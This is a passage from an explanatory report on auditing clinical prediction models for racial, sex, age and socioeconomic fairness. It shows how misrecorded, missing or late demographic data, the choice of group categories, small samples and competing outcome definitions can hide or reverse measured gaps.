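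*Racial Misclassification of American Indian and Alaska Native People* describes a study in which misrecorded race had a large effect on the data. The study began with 1,271 people who had been recorded at least once as American Indian or Alaska Native. A manual review found that 225 of them had immigrated from outside North America or needed an interpreter, mostly for languages of the Indian subcontinent and Southeast Asia. Somebody had probably taken "American Indian" to include people from India. Between 8% and 23% of these 225 people smoked, depending on the year, compared with 39% to 47% of the 898 people in the final cohort. If we use the midpoint of each range, including the 225 would have lowered the measured smoking rate from 43% to about 37%.

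With three or more groups, random errors can also create a gap. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 80% for White and American Indian patients and 60% for South Asian patients. If a fifth of the recorded American Indian patients are really South Asian, the group's apparent rate is 76%, four points below the rate for White patients.

### When errors widen or reverse a gap

Errors in recorded race or ethnicity may well be related to whether the model flags a patient. A patient with many visits has more data for the model to use and more chances to correct a wrong entry. *Health plan administrative records versus birth certificate records* found that the accuracy of children's recorded race depended on their number of medical visits. Accuracy also depended on the outcome, since the odds of a correct entry were about 200 times lower for stillborn children than for others.

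The next table uses the same 100 Black patients with the outcome. The model flags 60 of them, and 71 have the right race in the record. The assumed pattern of errors differs from row to row, but the 11 wrong entries from the other group stay the same.

| Black patients recorded as Black | Apparent rate, Black | Apparent rate, others |
|---|---|---|
| 43 of the 60 flagged, 28 of the 40 not flagged | 63% | 79% |
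| 36 of the 60 flagged, 35 of the 40 not flagged | 55% | 80% |
| 58 of the 60 flagged, 13 of the 40 not flagged | 82% | 78% |

The errors in the first row are unrelated to the flag. Those in the second row could occur if the model flags mainly patients who arrive too ill to answer questions, and they widen the gap to 25 points. Those in the third row could occur if the model flags mainly familiar patients with long records. They reverse the gap, so the model appears to work better for the group it serves worse.

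Knowing the sensitivity and specificity of the recorded race labels is not enough to correct an audit. Suppose the auditor knows that 11 of the 82 patients recorded as Black are not Black, and that 29 Black patients are recorded under another label, but not which patients these are. The model flagged 52 of the 82. If it flagged all of the 11 and none of the 29, it flagged 41 of the 100 Black patients. If it flagged none of the 11 and all of the 29, it flagged 81. The true rate for everyone else must be between 78% and 82%, so the auditor could not rule out that the model flagged Black patients and everyone else at the same rate.

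Venkataramani, Manski and Mullahy (2025), in *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification*, study a more general version of this problem, without assuming that either label is the true one. A research study and a clinic may classify the same person differently, even if both offer the same list of races. They find that the possible range for a group's risk can be very wide unless somebody has collected both labels for the same people. They suggest that an organisation that changes its categories should use the old and new lists side by side for a time, which would give auditors both labels for the same people.

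### What to do with missing entries

In Ouyang and colleagues' data, 19.3% of patients had no race or ethnicity recorded in the EHR. The share was 17.7% for White patients, 35.2% for Asian patients, and 39.1% for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. An auditor with only the EHR could see the overall share but not how it differed between groups.

Leaving out patients with no recorded race does not distort a group's results if they resemble the rest of their group. In the linked data, the White patients with no race in the EHR did not: 7.1% had a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, compared with 12.4% of patients whom the EHR listed as White. The figures for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients were much closer, at 13.0% and 13.7%. When census data filled the gaps and replaced conflicting entries, the difference in diagnosed diabetes between White patients and Native Hawaiian and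 Pacific Islander patients rose from 1.4 to 5.5 percentage points. Because these figures count diagnoses, patients with no recorded race may have lower rates because they had fewer visits at which a doctor could diagnose them, rather than because they had less disease.

Another option is to treat "Unknown" as its own group, and Straus and colleagues recommend including these patients in every report. This shows whether a model fails for people whose race the hospital does not know, but it reveals little about any racial group. Two thirds of the patients with no race in the EHR were White according to the census data, and about 6% were Asian, so a model could perform badly for the Asian patients without much effect on the result for "Unknown".

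### Entries that arrive late

Race that is missing from a patient's record may be added later. Gosciak and colleagues measured this delay in the American Family Cohort, the same collection of primary care records that Ouyang and colleagues used. It covers more than 1,000 practices in all 50 states and keeps a dated copy of every change to a patient's data. For 5,310,700 adults whose race was eventually recorded, they measured the time from when the patient's date of birth first appeared or when the practice first recorded anyone's race, whichever was later.

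Race data reached the registry late for 73% of these patients, and at least 60 days late for over half. Patients with late entries were older (58.8 years on average, compared with 56.0), made more visits, and had higher rates of all six diagnoses and procedures in the study. They were also more often White (81.2% compared with 77.5%) and less often Hispanic (10.0% compared with 13.5%). Because the dates show when data reached the registry, some of the delay happened after patients had reported their race. Delay was strongly associated with the practice's EHR software.

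To measure the effect, Gosciak and colleagues studied 1,776,729 patients from the first quarter of 2018. They computed each racial group's rates twice, first using only the race entries available when the quarter ended, which covered 59% of patients, and then using all the entries. Both calculations used the same diagnoses and procedures.

| Rate measured | Average error in a group's rate (points) | Average error in the gap between two groups (points) |
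|---|---|---|
| Diabetes diagnosis | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Hypertension diagnosis | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Depression diagnosis | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Depression screening | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Electrocardiogram | 3.86 | 2.06 |
| Haemoglobin A1c test | 4.78 | 1.34 |

The early figures were nearly always too low because the sicker patients were still missing. They were too low for most groups at once, so the gaps between groups were off by less than the rates.

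Errors were larger in some states and practices than in the national averages. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in hypertension between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the complete data showed a difference of more than five percentage points. At individual practices, 13.39% of the estimates for a racial group were wrong by more than 10 percentage points. Many of these practices probably had few patients in the group, so a few late entries could change the rate substantially.

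Gosciak and colleagues measured rates of diagnosis and testing, not a model's errors, and left the effect on models to future work. The risk from delayed recording is greatest when a hospital runs monthly audits of a new model, because the sickest patients may not yet have a recorded race. Delay matters less in an audit of old records, since 99.85% of the 2018 patients had an entry three years later. But the study left out about 900,000 patients whose race never appeared or was unreadable, and waiting would not fill in those records.

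### Guessing race from names and addresses

Auditors can also estimate missing race. Gosciak and colleagues tested a common method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding. It uses public statistics on how race varies with surname, first name and neighbourhood to calculate the probability $p_{ia}$ that patient $i$ belongs to group $a$. Each patient then counts towards every group in proportion to that probability:

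$$\text{estimated rate in group } a = \frac{\sum_i p_{ia}\,Y_i}{\sum_i p_{ia}}$$

The method identified Hispanic patients well (AUROC 0.94) but was much worse at identifying American Indian and Alaska Native patients (0.68). It brought the early estimates of each group's rates closer to the final ones for all six outcomes, though some improvements were small, and it often overestimated the rates for minority groups. Estimates of the gaps between groups, which matter most in a fairness audit, improved significantly for only three of the six outcomes (diabetes diagnoses, electrocardiograms and haemoglobin A1c tests).

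The weighting itself can hide a difference between groups. Suppose 100 patients have the outcome, 50 of them Black and 50 White, and each patient's name and address give a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being White. If the model flags 60% of the Black patients and 80% of the White patients, the formula gives 70% for both groups. It can detect a difference only to the extent that the difference follows names and neighbourhoods.

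De-identified databases such as MIMIC have no names or addresses, so this method is available mainly to hospitals and others with access to the original records. They can also use it to find faulty entries. Ouyang and colleagues suggest comparing each practice's recorded races with the predicted ones, which could reveal practices that record almost no Hispanic patients. In their data, ten of the 1,290 practices accounted for 28% of the patients who were Hispanic in the census data but not in the EHR.

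## Which groups to compare and how finely to divide them

Even if a hospital recorded every patient's ethnicity correctly, an auditor would still have to decide which groups to combine. Patients describe themselves as Dominican, Korean or Cape Verdean, and an audit that kept every answer separate would have dozens of groups, most of them tiny. Combining groups bases each error rate on more patients but averages out differences between the groups.

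### Twenty-six groups instead of four

Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, measured how much the usual broad race categories hide differences in how well risk scores perform. They used 418,000 visits by 201,000 adults to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, where patients can choose a broad category such as "Asian" or a narrower one such as "Asian - Chinese". The data had four broad groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) containing 26 granular ones. Patients who chose only the broad category formed a separate granular group.

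The researchers tested five risk scores. Two were existing bedside scores computed from vital signs and age. The other three were regression models they trained on the hospital's data, one for each outcome: admission to hospital (about 45% of visits), death in hospital or a move to intensive care within 12 hours (6%), and a return to the emergency department within 72 hours (3%). They computed the false positive rate, the false negative rate, AUROC and AUPRC, which summarises positive predictive value across all thresholds.

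Three outcomes and four broad groups gave 12 combinations to test on each metric. For the trained models, after correction for multiple testing, at least one granular group differed significantly from its broad group in all 12 combinations for the false positive rate, eight for the false negative rate, eight for AUPRC and six for AUROC.

Movva and colleagues then compared the spread of each metric across the four broad groups with its average spread across the granular groups within each broad group. The spread within broad groups was larger for 9 of the 12 pairs of outcome and metric, and sometimes more than twice as large. Small groups give noisier estimates, which could inflate the spread within broad groups, so the researchers also shrank the broad groups to the average size of the granular ones. The spread within broad groups was still larger for the same 9 pairs.

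The admission model had a higher AUPRC for Salvadoran patients and a lower one for Colombian patients than for Hispanic patients as a whole, so a single "Hispanic" row describes neither group accurately. Part of such a gap comes from differences in outcome rates, because AUPRC rises with the outcome rate even for a model that guesses at random.

Brazilian patients, whom the database classifies as White, had worse AUPRC than White patients overall for all three outcomes. They also had more false negatives and fewer false positives for admission. Movva and colleagues say the model under-predicts these patients' risk, but the error rates alone do not show that. Brazilian patients were admitted less often, and if they were younger or healthier, even a perfectly calibrated model would give them lower scores, so more of their admissions would fall below a shared threshold.

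The comparison of spreads weights every granular group equally, whatever its size. But 92% of White patients' visits and 83% of Black patients' visits came from people who chose only the broad category, so the finer division changed little for most of these patients. It mainly separated out people who named a country or region, many of them probably immigrants. The study also covers only one emergency department. Its results are better evidence that broad categories hide differences than that a model will fail the same groups elsewhere.

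### The federal categories

Most American hospitals use broad racial and ethnic categories that follow the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the directive's three versions. The 1977 version had four races and a separate choice between Hispanic and not Hispanic. In 1997, OMB split Pacific Islanders from Asians and made patients' own answers the preferred source. The 2024 revision combined the race and ethnicity questions, added a Middle Eastern or North African category, and made more detailed categories the default.

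OMB's 2024 *Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* lists seven minimum race and ethnicity categories: White, Black, Asian, Hispanic, Middle Eastern or North African, American Indian or Alaska Native, and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. It defines them as socio-political constructs, not biological ones. People can choose more than one.

A patient with Lebanese grandparents was classified as White under the 1997 standard and can now be classified as Middle Eastern or North African. The exact number of patients affected is unknown. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Im, Passel and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates for 2024 from 3.1 to 5.2 million people, depending on how researchers count ancestry, race and language. To compare years before and after a hospital switched standards, an auditor has to put this group back into White, which is possible only for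 patients who did not also choose another category.

The switch will be slow. OMB (2026) gave the large federal agencies until March 28, 2027 to submit their plans, a year later than the previous deadline. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the deadline for updating the data collections has moved from March to September 2029. The directive applies to federal agencies, so hospitals may adopt it at different times, and a study that pools several hospitals could include data recorded under both versions in the same year.

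In September 2026, the Trump administration proposed dropping race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. The questions would stay on the American Community Survey, a smaller sample survey, according to Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026). Auditors need census counts to check whether a cohort resembles the local population and to guess race from surnames and addresses, but an audit of a hospital's own patients does not otherwise need them.

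### What an "Other" group can show

Auditors usually put groups that are too small to analyse into "Other", or go further and compare White patients with everyone else, as Pfohl and colleagues did in MIMIC-III. *Preparing for the bedside*, which describes a model that predicts postpartum depression, also used White and Non-White, on the grounds that women of colour face higher barriers to care for this condition. That is a reason to examine the results for women of colour, but not to average them together.

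Suppose a model's true positive rate is 80% for White patients, 90% for Asian patients and 70% for Black patients, and equal numbers of Asian and Black patients have the outcome. An audit that combines Asian and Black patients into one Non-White group finds a rate of 80% for that group, and so no gap with White patients.

A bad result for "Other" is more informative than a good one. If its true positive rate is 60%, at least one of the groups inside it has a rate of 60% or less, so an auditor has reason to look further. If the rate is 80%, one of the groups could still have a rate of 40%. A result for "Other" also cannot be applied to another hospital, because the mix of patients in it changes. The category included Black patients in MIMIC-III but not at Stanford.

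Some people also choose "other" themselves. Under the old federal questions, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people regularly ticked "some other race", according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*. An auditor who finds "Other" in a database should therefore ask whether it means a rare group, several merged groups, or people who found no suitable box. It is still better to keep these patients in the audit, since the hospital will use the model on them too.

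### How many patients a rate needs

The precision of a true positive rate depends on the number of patients in the group who had the outcome, not on the size of the group. If $n$ patients had the outcome and the model flagged a share $\hat{p}$ of them, a good 95% interval for small samples is the Wilson interval, with $z = 1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

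The table applies it to a model that flagged 80% of the patients with the outcome. The last two columns give the chance that a standard test at the 5% level would detect a real gap, assuming the comparison group is so large that its 80% rate is known exactly.

| Patients with the outcome | Flagged | 95% interval | Chance of detecting a true rate of 60% | Chance of detecting a true rate of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
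| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% | 40% | 11% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% | Over 99% | About 90% |

With 20 patients in a group, an audit would miss a gap of 20 percentage points more often than it would find it. A result of "no significant gap" is therefore weak evidence that the model performs equally well for that group. A confidence interval is more useful than a significance test, because a reader who sees "58% to 92%" can tell that the audit has not ruled out a serious problem.

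If 5% of patients have the outcome, a group needs 400 patients in the test data to include 20 with the outcome, and 4,000 to include 200. If the developers set aside 10% of their patients for testing, the group needs 40,000 patients in the database to have 4,000 in the test data. Only Hispanic and White patients at Stanford come close to or exceed that number.

*Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models* audited three models that detect a rare heart disease, using 3,416 patients with heart failure, of whom 177 had the disease. The disease affected 19% of Black patients and 3% to 5% of each other racial and ethnic group. At those lower rates, a group of 200 patients would have six to ten cases. The audit flags a disparity when the ratio between two groups' rates, such as their true positive rates, breaks an "80% rule" borrowed from employment law. In a group with eight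 cases, missing one more patient lowers the true positive rate by 12.5 points, which can be enough to break the rule.

Small groups can also produce false alarms. *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* describes an automated audit that used HIV trial data to compare a mortality model's errors by several attributes. The model missed 75% of deaths among women and 33% among men. This was the largest gap in false negative rates, so the program made gender its main fairness priority. These rates are simple fractions, three quarters and one third, which suggests there were few deaths. If the model missed three of four deaths among women, the 95% interval runs from 30% to 95%, which includes the men's rate. Choosing the largest of several gaps tends to single out small groups, because their estimates vary the most.

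Testing many groups makes small samples a bigger problem. With 26 groups and no real differences, testing each at the 5% level would flag one or two by chance. The usual correction divides the 5% by 26, but this cuts the chance of finding a 20-point gap in a group with 20 outcomes from 40% to about 13%. Movva and colleagues had enough visits to use the correction for common outcomes. Their smallest group, 250 Cuban patients with 779 visits, would have had about 350 admissions at the average rate but only about 23 returns within 72 hours.

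### Intersections

An audit by race and another by sex can both show no disparity even when the model performs worse for Black women. Suppose four groups each have 100 patients with the outcome, and the model flags 60 of the Black women, 80 of the Black men, 80 of the White women and 60 of the White men. The true positive rate is 70% for Black patients, White patients, women and men. The 20-point gaps appear only when the audit compares groups defined by both race and sex.

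Combined groups matter in practice, although checking one attribute at a time rarely hides the gaps between them completely. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* tested models that predict which emergency patients will need a hospital bed, using data from Beth Israel Deaconess and Boston Children's Hospital. The researchers corrected the models in two ways. One reduced errors for each racial or ethnic group and each sex separately, and the other reduced them for every combination, such as Hispanic women.

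Correcting for combinations of attributes reduced errors in the combined groups more than correcting for single attributes, which had left some of those errors in place. Compared with no correction, it lowered calibration error in these groups by 22.3% at Beth Israel Deaconess and 28.3% at Boston Children's, and false negative rates by 11.3% and 6.3%. AUROC did not fall at either hospital, but AUPRC fell by 4.5% at Boston Children's. These figures measure improvement rather than the original gaps, so an auditor cannot use them to estimate how badly a model usually serves Black women.

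*FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) tested combinations of fairness methods on a stroke model and compared the results across combined groups. Some combinations improved both fairness and accuracy, and others were useless or harmful.

The emergency study included only race, ethnicity and sex, and only combinations with at least 0.1% of the population. Groups shrink quickly as an auditor adds attributes. Seven racial categories, two sexes, four age bands and four types of insurance make 224 combinations. To have 20 patients with the outcome in each, an audit would need 4,480 patients with the outcome, spread evenly, or about 90,000 patients in total at an outcome rate of 5%. Patients are not spread evenly, so an auditor can check a few combinations that matter for the disease but not all of them.

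### Sex and gender

The field researchers use to compare men and women is often named "gender" but contains sex, as in the OMOP format at Stanford. A health record can have separate fields for legal sex, sex assigned at birth and gender identity, but hospitals usually fill in only legal sex. *When algorithms infer gender* (Gronsbell, Thurston and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1.5 million adults at Mass General Brigham in Boston, where every patient had a legal sex on record but only 20% had a gender identity or sex assigned at birth. In Ontario, 0.8% of nearly 400,000 primary care patients had a gender identity on record.

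An audit that uses this field can compare men with women, but it cannot show how a model works for transgender patients. Some researchers therefore infer gender from the rest of the record. Gronsbell and colleagues reviewed 20 studies that did this, 19 of which used fixed rules. These rules use diagnosis codes such as gender dysphoria, words such as "transgender" in clinical notes, hormone prescriptions, surgical procedures, or a mismatch between two of the fields.

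The review criticizes the algorithms for using poor data, building in assumptions about gender, and being designed and validated in biased ways, and it warns that others could misuse them. Of the 20 studies, 11 reported only positive predictive value, as often happens with disease definitions, and two did no validation. Most of the others checked the algorithm against the patient's chart, where a patient's identity may not be recorded. Only two compared it with what patients said about themselves.

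| Study | True positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Fenway Health, a Boston clinic specialising in sexual and gender minorities | 87% | 89% |
| Veterans Health Administration, using diagnosis codes only | 34% | 48% |

The second result would seriously distort a fairness audit. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 60% for transgender veterans and 80% for everyone else. If 48% of the inferred group are transgender and the errors in inferring membership are random, the group's measured rate is about 70%, and the gap appears half as large as it is. Those errors are unlikely to be random, because a patient with a diagnosis code for gender dysphoria has discussed it with a doctor and probably has a longer record for the model to use than a patient who has not.

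Better data may not become available soon in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) reports that, since January 2025, the federal government has removed gender identity from nearly all of its future data collection.

### Age bands

Age is recorded accurately, but an auditor has to divide it into bands, and where the cuts fall affects the gap between groups. In the invented example below, a mortality model flags a larger share of deaths at older ages.

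| Age | Deaths | Flagged | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–49 | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 50–64 | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| 65–74 | 100 | 76 | 76% |
| 75 and over | 200 | 170 | 85% |

Splitting patients at age 50 gives true positive rates of 40% for the younger group and 77% for the older group, a gap of 37 points. Splitting at 65 gives 56% and 82%, a gap of 26 points, and splitting at 75 gives 66% and 85%, a gap of 19 points. The largest gap is based on only 20 deaths. Several age bands are better than two, and a curve of the true positive rate against age would avoid the need to choose where to split.

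Some ways of dividing patients into groups also separate them by other characteristics. For example, most Americans qualify for Medicare at 65, so patients just above and below that age often have different insurers.

It is also less clear that error rates should be equal across age groups than across racial groups. Most diseases become more common with age, so a well-calibrated model gives younger patients lower scores, and a single threshold flags a smaller share of the younger patients who have the outcome. For this reason, a stroke model in the automated audit mentioned above had its largest gap across age groups. The program still marked the gap as clinically relevant, because younger patients with strokes could go undetected. An auditor could reasonably check calibration within each age band first, and then ask whether the missed younger patients would have gained more from early treatment.

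### Insurance and neighbourhood

Few hospital databases record income, so auditors often use insurance instead. Medicaid is a fair marker of poverty among adults under 65, although states set different income limits. Medicare is not a good marker because it covers people over 65 whether they are rich or poor, and comparing it with private insurance largely compares old patients with young ones. It makes more sense to compare Medicaid, uninsured and private patients under 65. Older patients with both Medicare and Medicaid are the poorer ones, but a database that records only one insurer per admission does not identify them.

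Insurance can also change during the stay. Hospitals often help uninsured patients apply for Medicaid, and a long stay leaves more time to finish the application. If the database keeps only the final insurer, some patients who were sick enough to stay longer move from the uninsured group to the Medicaid group. The auditor should use the insurer recorded at the index time, if the database keeps it.

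Neighbourhood measures rank small areas by income, education, employment and housing, and assign each patient the rank of the area they live in. They hide differences between people in the same area. Suppose 40% of patients in the most deprived areas are poor, compared with 10% elsewhere, and the model's true positive rate is 20 points lower for poor patients wherever they live. The gap between areas is then only $(0.4 - 0.1) \times 20 = 6$ points. Neighbourhood measures work better when the area itself causes the gap, for example because the nearest clinic is far away. They cannot be used with de-identified databases that lack addresses.

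### Standard groups or groups chosen for the model

Auditors rarely compare anything other than demographic groups. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health-care AI from 2020 to 2024.

| Type of group | Studies | Most common examples |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 66 (90%) | Sex (49), race or ethnicity (47), age (26) |
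| Socioeconomic | 14 (19%) | Insurance (6), income (5), education (5) |
| Clinical | 10 (14%) | Disease status (3) |
| System or institution | 4 (5%) | Hospital location (2), type of scanner |

All but one of the 66 used legally protected characteristics, but none of the 73 studies used disability, which is also protected, or limited English proficiency. The search required the phrase "bias mitigation", so the review leaves out audits that only measured errors.

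The researchers also held 28 interviews and focus groups with patients, clinicians and developers about three tools at Stanford's hospital, and identified 11 groups at risk. For a tool that predicts which repeat blood tests are unnecessary, clinicians worried about patients on dialysis or blood thinners, whose results can change quickly. For a tool that interprets electrocardiograms, a developer named young Black athletes, whose healthy hearts can produce a pattern that looks like disease. For a readmission model, patients and a clinician named people with limited English, who may misunderstand their discharge instructions.

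These are sensible worries, but nobody measured the tools' errors in the 11 groups. Interviews are also limited to what participants have noticed. One clinician could think of no way the blood test tool would affect racial minorities differently, but that is weak evidence that it affects them the same way.

The main argument for standard categories, such as the federal groups, is that they let an auditor compare a model across hospitals and years and let readers combine the results with those of other studies. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a count of 14 different racial schemes in 60 papers on algorithmic fairness, which makes the papers' results hard to combine. Fixed categories also prevent an auditor from trying several divisions and reporting the one with the smallest gap.

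Groups chosen by clinical context can reveal model failures that are unrelated to standard categories. Mahamadou and colleagues describe an approved breast cancer screening system that performed equally well across race, ethnicity and age but worse for certain types of image and tumour. An audit by demographic group alone would have missed these differences. Clinical groups also have weaknesses. They depend on the same diagnosis codes and test results as the outcome, and they may leave out untreated patients.

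Most audits could use both approaches. An auditor could always report the federal categories and add two or three groups, choosing them before seeing any error rates and stating the clinical reason for each. The clinical groups may also explain a racial gap. In another breast cancer example that Mahamadou and colleagues cite, improving a model for patients with dense breast tissue narrowed the gap for Black patients.

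## Repeating one audit under several definitions

Auditors can usually defend more than one choice of cohort, outcome and groups. The most direct way to find out how much these choices matter is to repeat the audit with different ones. Few researchers have done this with hospital data, and the clearest example comes from Florida.

### Three definitions of type 2 diabetes

In *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. They used OneFlorida+, a research network that links hospital records, mostly from Florida, with Medicaid and Medicare claims. The disease has no generally accepted definition, as *Assessing the Impact of Computable Type 2 Diabetes Phenotypes* points out, so they tried three.

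| Definition | Requirement | Patients | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated codes | A diabetes code at two outpatient visits within 18 months, or at one inpatient stay | 24,043 | 19.5% | 13.6% |
| Code plus drug | A diabetes code, then a prescription for a diabetes drug within 90 days | 12,458 | 20.0% | 16.3% |
| Code plus laboratory value | A diabetes code, then a haemoglobin A1c of 6.5% or more within 90 days | 4,092 | 21.1% | 11.6% |

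Of the 34,130 patients who met at least one definition, only 802 (2.3%) met all three. The published overlaps imply that about 3,000 patients met both the repeated-codes and the code-plus-drug definitions. That is surprisingly few, because patients taking a diabetes drug normally return to a doctor, who enters the code again.

For each definition, the researchers matched every patient with diabetes to one patient of the same age and sex who had no diabetes code. They set the index time 60 days before the first diagnosis and used data from the 12 months before that time, including race, blood pressure, smoking and other diagnoses. The models were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The table gives the false positive rates of the models trained and tested on all patients.

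| Definition | White | Hispanic | Black | Black minus White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated codes | 7.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | +11.3 points |
| Code plus drug | 8.9% | 10.1% | 4.9% | −4.0 points |
| Code plus laboratory value | 5.9% | 4.9% | 1.1% | −4.8 points |

An auditor who required repeated codes would conclude that the model wrongly flags Black patients two and a half times as often as White patients. An auditor who required a code plus a drug would conclude that it wrongly flags White patients nearly twice as often as Black patients, and with a code plus a laboratory value, more than five times as often. Sun and colleagues had also found that different definitions of diabetes can favour opposite groups, but they audited the definitions rather than a model.

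The gap for repeated codes was also the outlier within each insurance programme. In the order of the table, the gaps were +9.2, 0.0 and −1.2 points among Medicaid patients and +7.6, −4.6 and −3.9 points among Medicare patients.

Huang and colleagues nevertheless write that the models had "constantly larger" false positive rates for Black and Hispanic patients. In their table, this does not hold for Black patients under two of the three definitions.

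### When the record captures little of a patient's care

The study's main subject was record continuity, the extent to which a hospital's records capture the care a patient receives anywhere. With claims as the reference, Huang and colleagues measured it as

$$\text{MPEC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{outpatient visits in the EHR}}{\text{outpatient visits in claims}} + \frac{\text{inpatient stays in the EHR}}{\text{inpatient stays in claims}}\right)$$

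MPEC stands for "mean proportion of encounters captured". A score of 20% or more counted as high continuity. This threshold is low, but only a quarter of the patients with repeated codes reached it.

Under the repeated-codes definition, a model trained on high-continuity patients had an AUROC of 0.901 on high-continuity patients and 0.569 on low-continuity patients, not much better than chance. A model trained on low-continuity patients had an AUROC of 0.795 on low-continuity patients and 0.600 on high-continuity patients. Huang and colleagues conclude that models built on patients with well-captured data do not transfer to other patients.

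That may be right, but they do not describe keeping test patients out of the training data. A random forest can partly memorise the patients it was trained on, so any overlap would make each model look better on its own group than on the other. Overlap would also make false positive rates too low, perhaps most of all in the small laboratory-value dataset.

Training on different patients also changed the racial gap. The next table gives the false positive rate for Black patients minus the rate for White patients, with every model tested on all patients.

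| Training data | Repeated codes | Code plus drug | Code plus laboratory value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-continuity patients | +13.6 points | −1.0 points | −4.6 points |
| Low-continuity patients | +25.0 points | +1.4 points | −2.0 points |
| All patients | +11.3 points | −4.0 points | −4.8 points |

All nine results come from one network and one type of model. The choice of diabetes definition affected the gap more than the choice of training patients did.

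Continuity differs by race, so restricting a cohort to patients with high continuity changes its racial make-up. Under the repeated-codes definition, 20% of White, 35% of Black and 39% of Hispanic patients had high continuity. Much of this difference comes from insurance. About 40% of Medicaid patients had high continuity, compared with 11% of Medicare patients, and 72% of Black patients were in Medicaid, compared with 38% of White patients.

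*Develop and validate a fair machine learning model* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same network, included adults in Florida Medicaid with or without diabetes. Lee and colleagues changed the formula because MPEC is undefined for patients with no inpatient stays in the claims. For these patients, they use only the outpatient half. If the hospital recorded three of such a patient's ten outpatient visits, this gives 30%, whereas counting the missing inpatient half as zero gives 15%. They also raised the threshold to 30%, the level at which 42 diagnoses and drugs looked about the same in the hospital record alone as in the linked data.

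Their counts work out to 17% of Hispanic, 25% of White and 28% of Black patients with high continuity. In Huang and colleagues' Medicaid sample, Hispanic patients were the best captured of these groups, at 50%, and White patients the worst, at 33%. The two samples differ in more than the formula, but restricting a cohort to "patients with good records" could raise or lower the share of Hispanic patients, depending on how the researcher defines "good".

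Most hospitals have no linked claims, so Lee and colleagues also built a model to identify high-continuity patients from hospital data alone. It missed 60% of high-continuity Hispanic patients and 35% of high-continuity White patients. A fairness correction changed these rates to 46% and 50%, narrowing the gap partly by making the model miss more White patients.

### What the Florida study cannot separate

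Each new diabetes definition changed the labels the model learned from, the labels the researchers scored it against, and the patients in the test, because each definition had its own matched group. These changes happened together, so the results don't show which one reversed the gap.

Patients who met only part of a definition were excluded, although a hospital would have to score them. For example, someone with a diabetes code but no A1c result was not a case under the laboratory definition, and could not be a control either, because controls had no diabetes code. The matched controls were also about as old as the patients with diabetes, whose average age was 64 to 66, so the false positive rates do not apply to everyone without diabetes.

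Controls did not have to match cases on race, and race was a model input. In one set of patients, removing race lowered the AUROC from 0.838 to 0.698. If the racial mix of cases and controls differed between definitions, the models could have learned different links between race and diabetes. Huang and colleagues report the racial mix only for the cases.

They name the false negative rate as their main fairness measure, because a missed case is a missed chance to prevent diabetes, but their tables contain only false positive rates. The paper has other signs of an unfinished draft. The study dates and some patient counts are still written as "xx", and the reported median continuity of 34.4% is impossible if three quarters of patients scored below 20%. No journal version seems to have appeared. Lee and colleagues, who include three of the original researchers, still cited it as a preprint in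 July 2026.

Chance is a less likely explanation for the reversal. Assuming controls had the same racial mix as cases, the Black–White gaps would be larger than sampling error even if the test data included only a fifth of the patients.

A cleaner design changes one thing at a time. In UK Biobank, Jeong and colleagues gave every model the same inputs and tested it on participants who were not in its training data, so the ranking of their anaemia models reversed only because the outcome used to score them changed. When that outcome was low haemoglobin at enrolment, the model trained on blood results had an AUROC 0.08 higher than the one trained on later diagnoses. Its AUROC was 0.06 lower when the outcome was a diagnosis in the next five years.

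Changing only the training label can also affect groups differently. In the same study, the diabetes model found a larger share of the cases among non-white participants, but not among white participants, when it was trained on blood results instead of recorded diagnoses.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports another result that depended on the label. The study measured how differently a model learns from each group's data. Among patients predicted to be at high risk, this measure showed a significant difference between Black and White patients when the label was cost, but the difference disappeared when the label was the number of chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, the difference was significant whichever label the researchers used. Repeating an audit can therefore also show which findings do not depend on the definition.

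### Running every combination

Multiverse analysis is a systematic way of repeating an analysis. Psychologists introduced it after many published findings in their field failed to replicate, partly because researchers can process the same data in many ways and report only one. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, adapted it to fairness:

1. List every decision in the analysis and the reasonable options for each.
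2. Form every combination of options. Each combination is a "universe".
3. Compute the fairness metric in every universe.
4. Report the whole distribution and work out which decisions account for most of the variation.

For a diabetes audit, three disease definitions, three continuity rules, two ways of handling unknown race and two minimum ages would make 36 universes.

Simson and colleagues predicted which Americans on low incomes have public health insurance, using census survey data rather than hospital records. Their metric was the equalized odds difference, the larger of the biggest gap in true positive rates and the biggest gap in false positive rates between any two racial groups:

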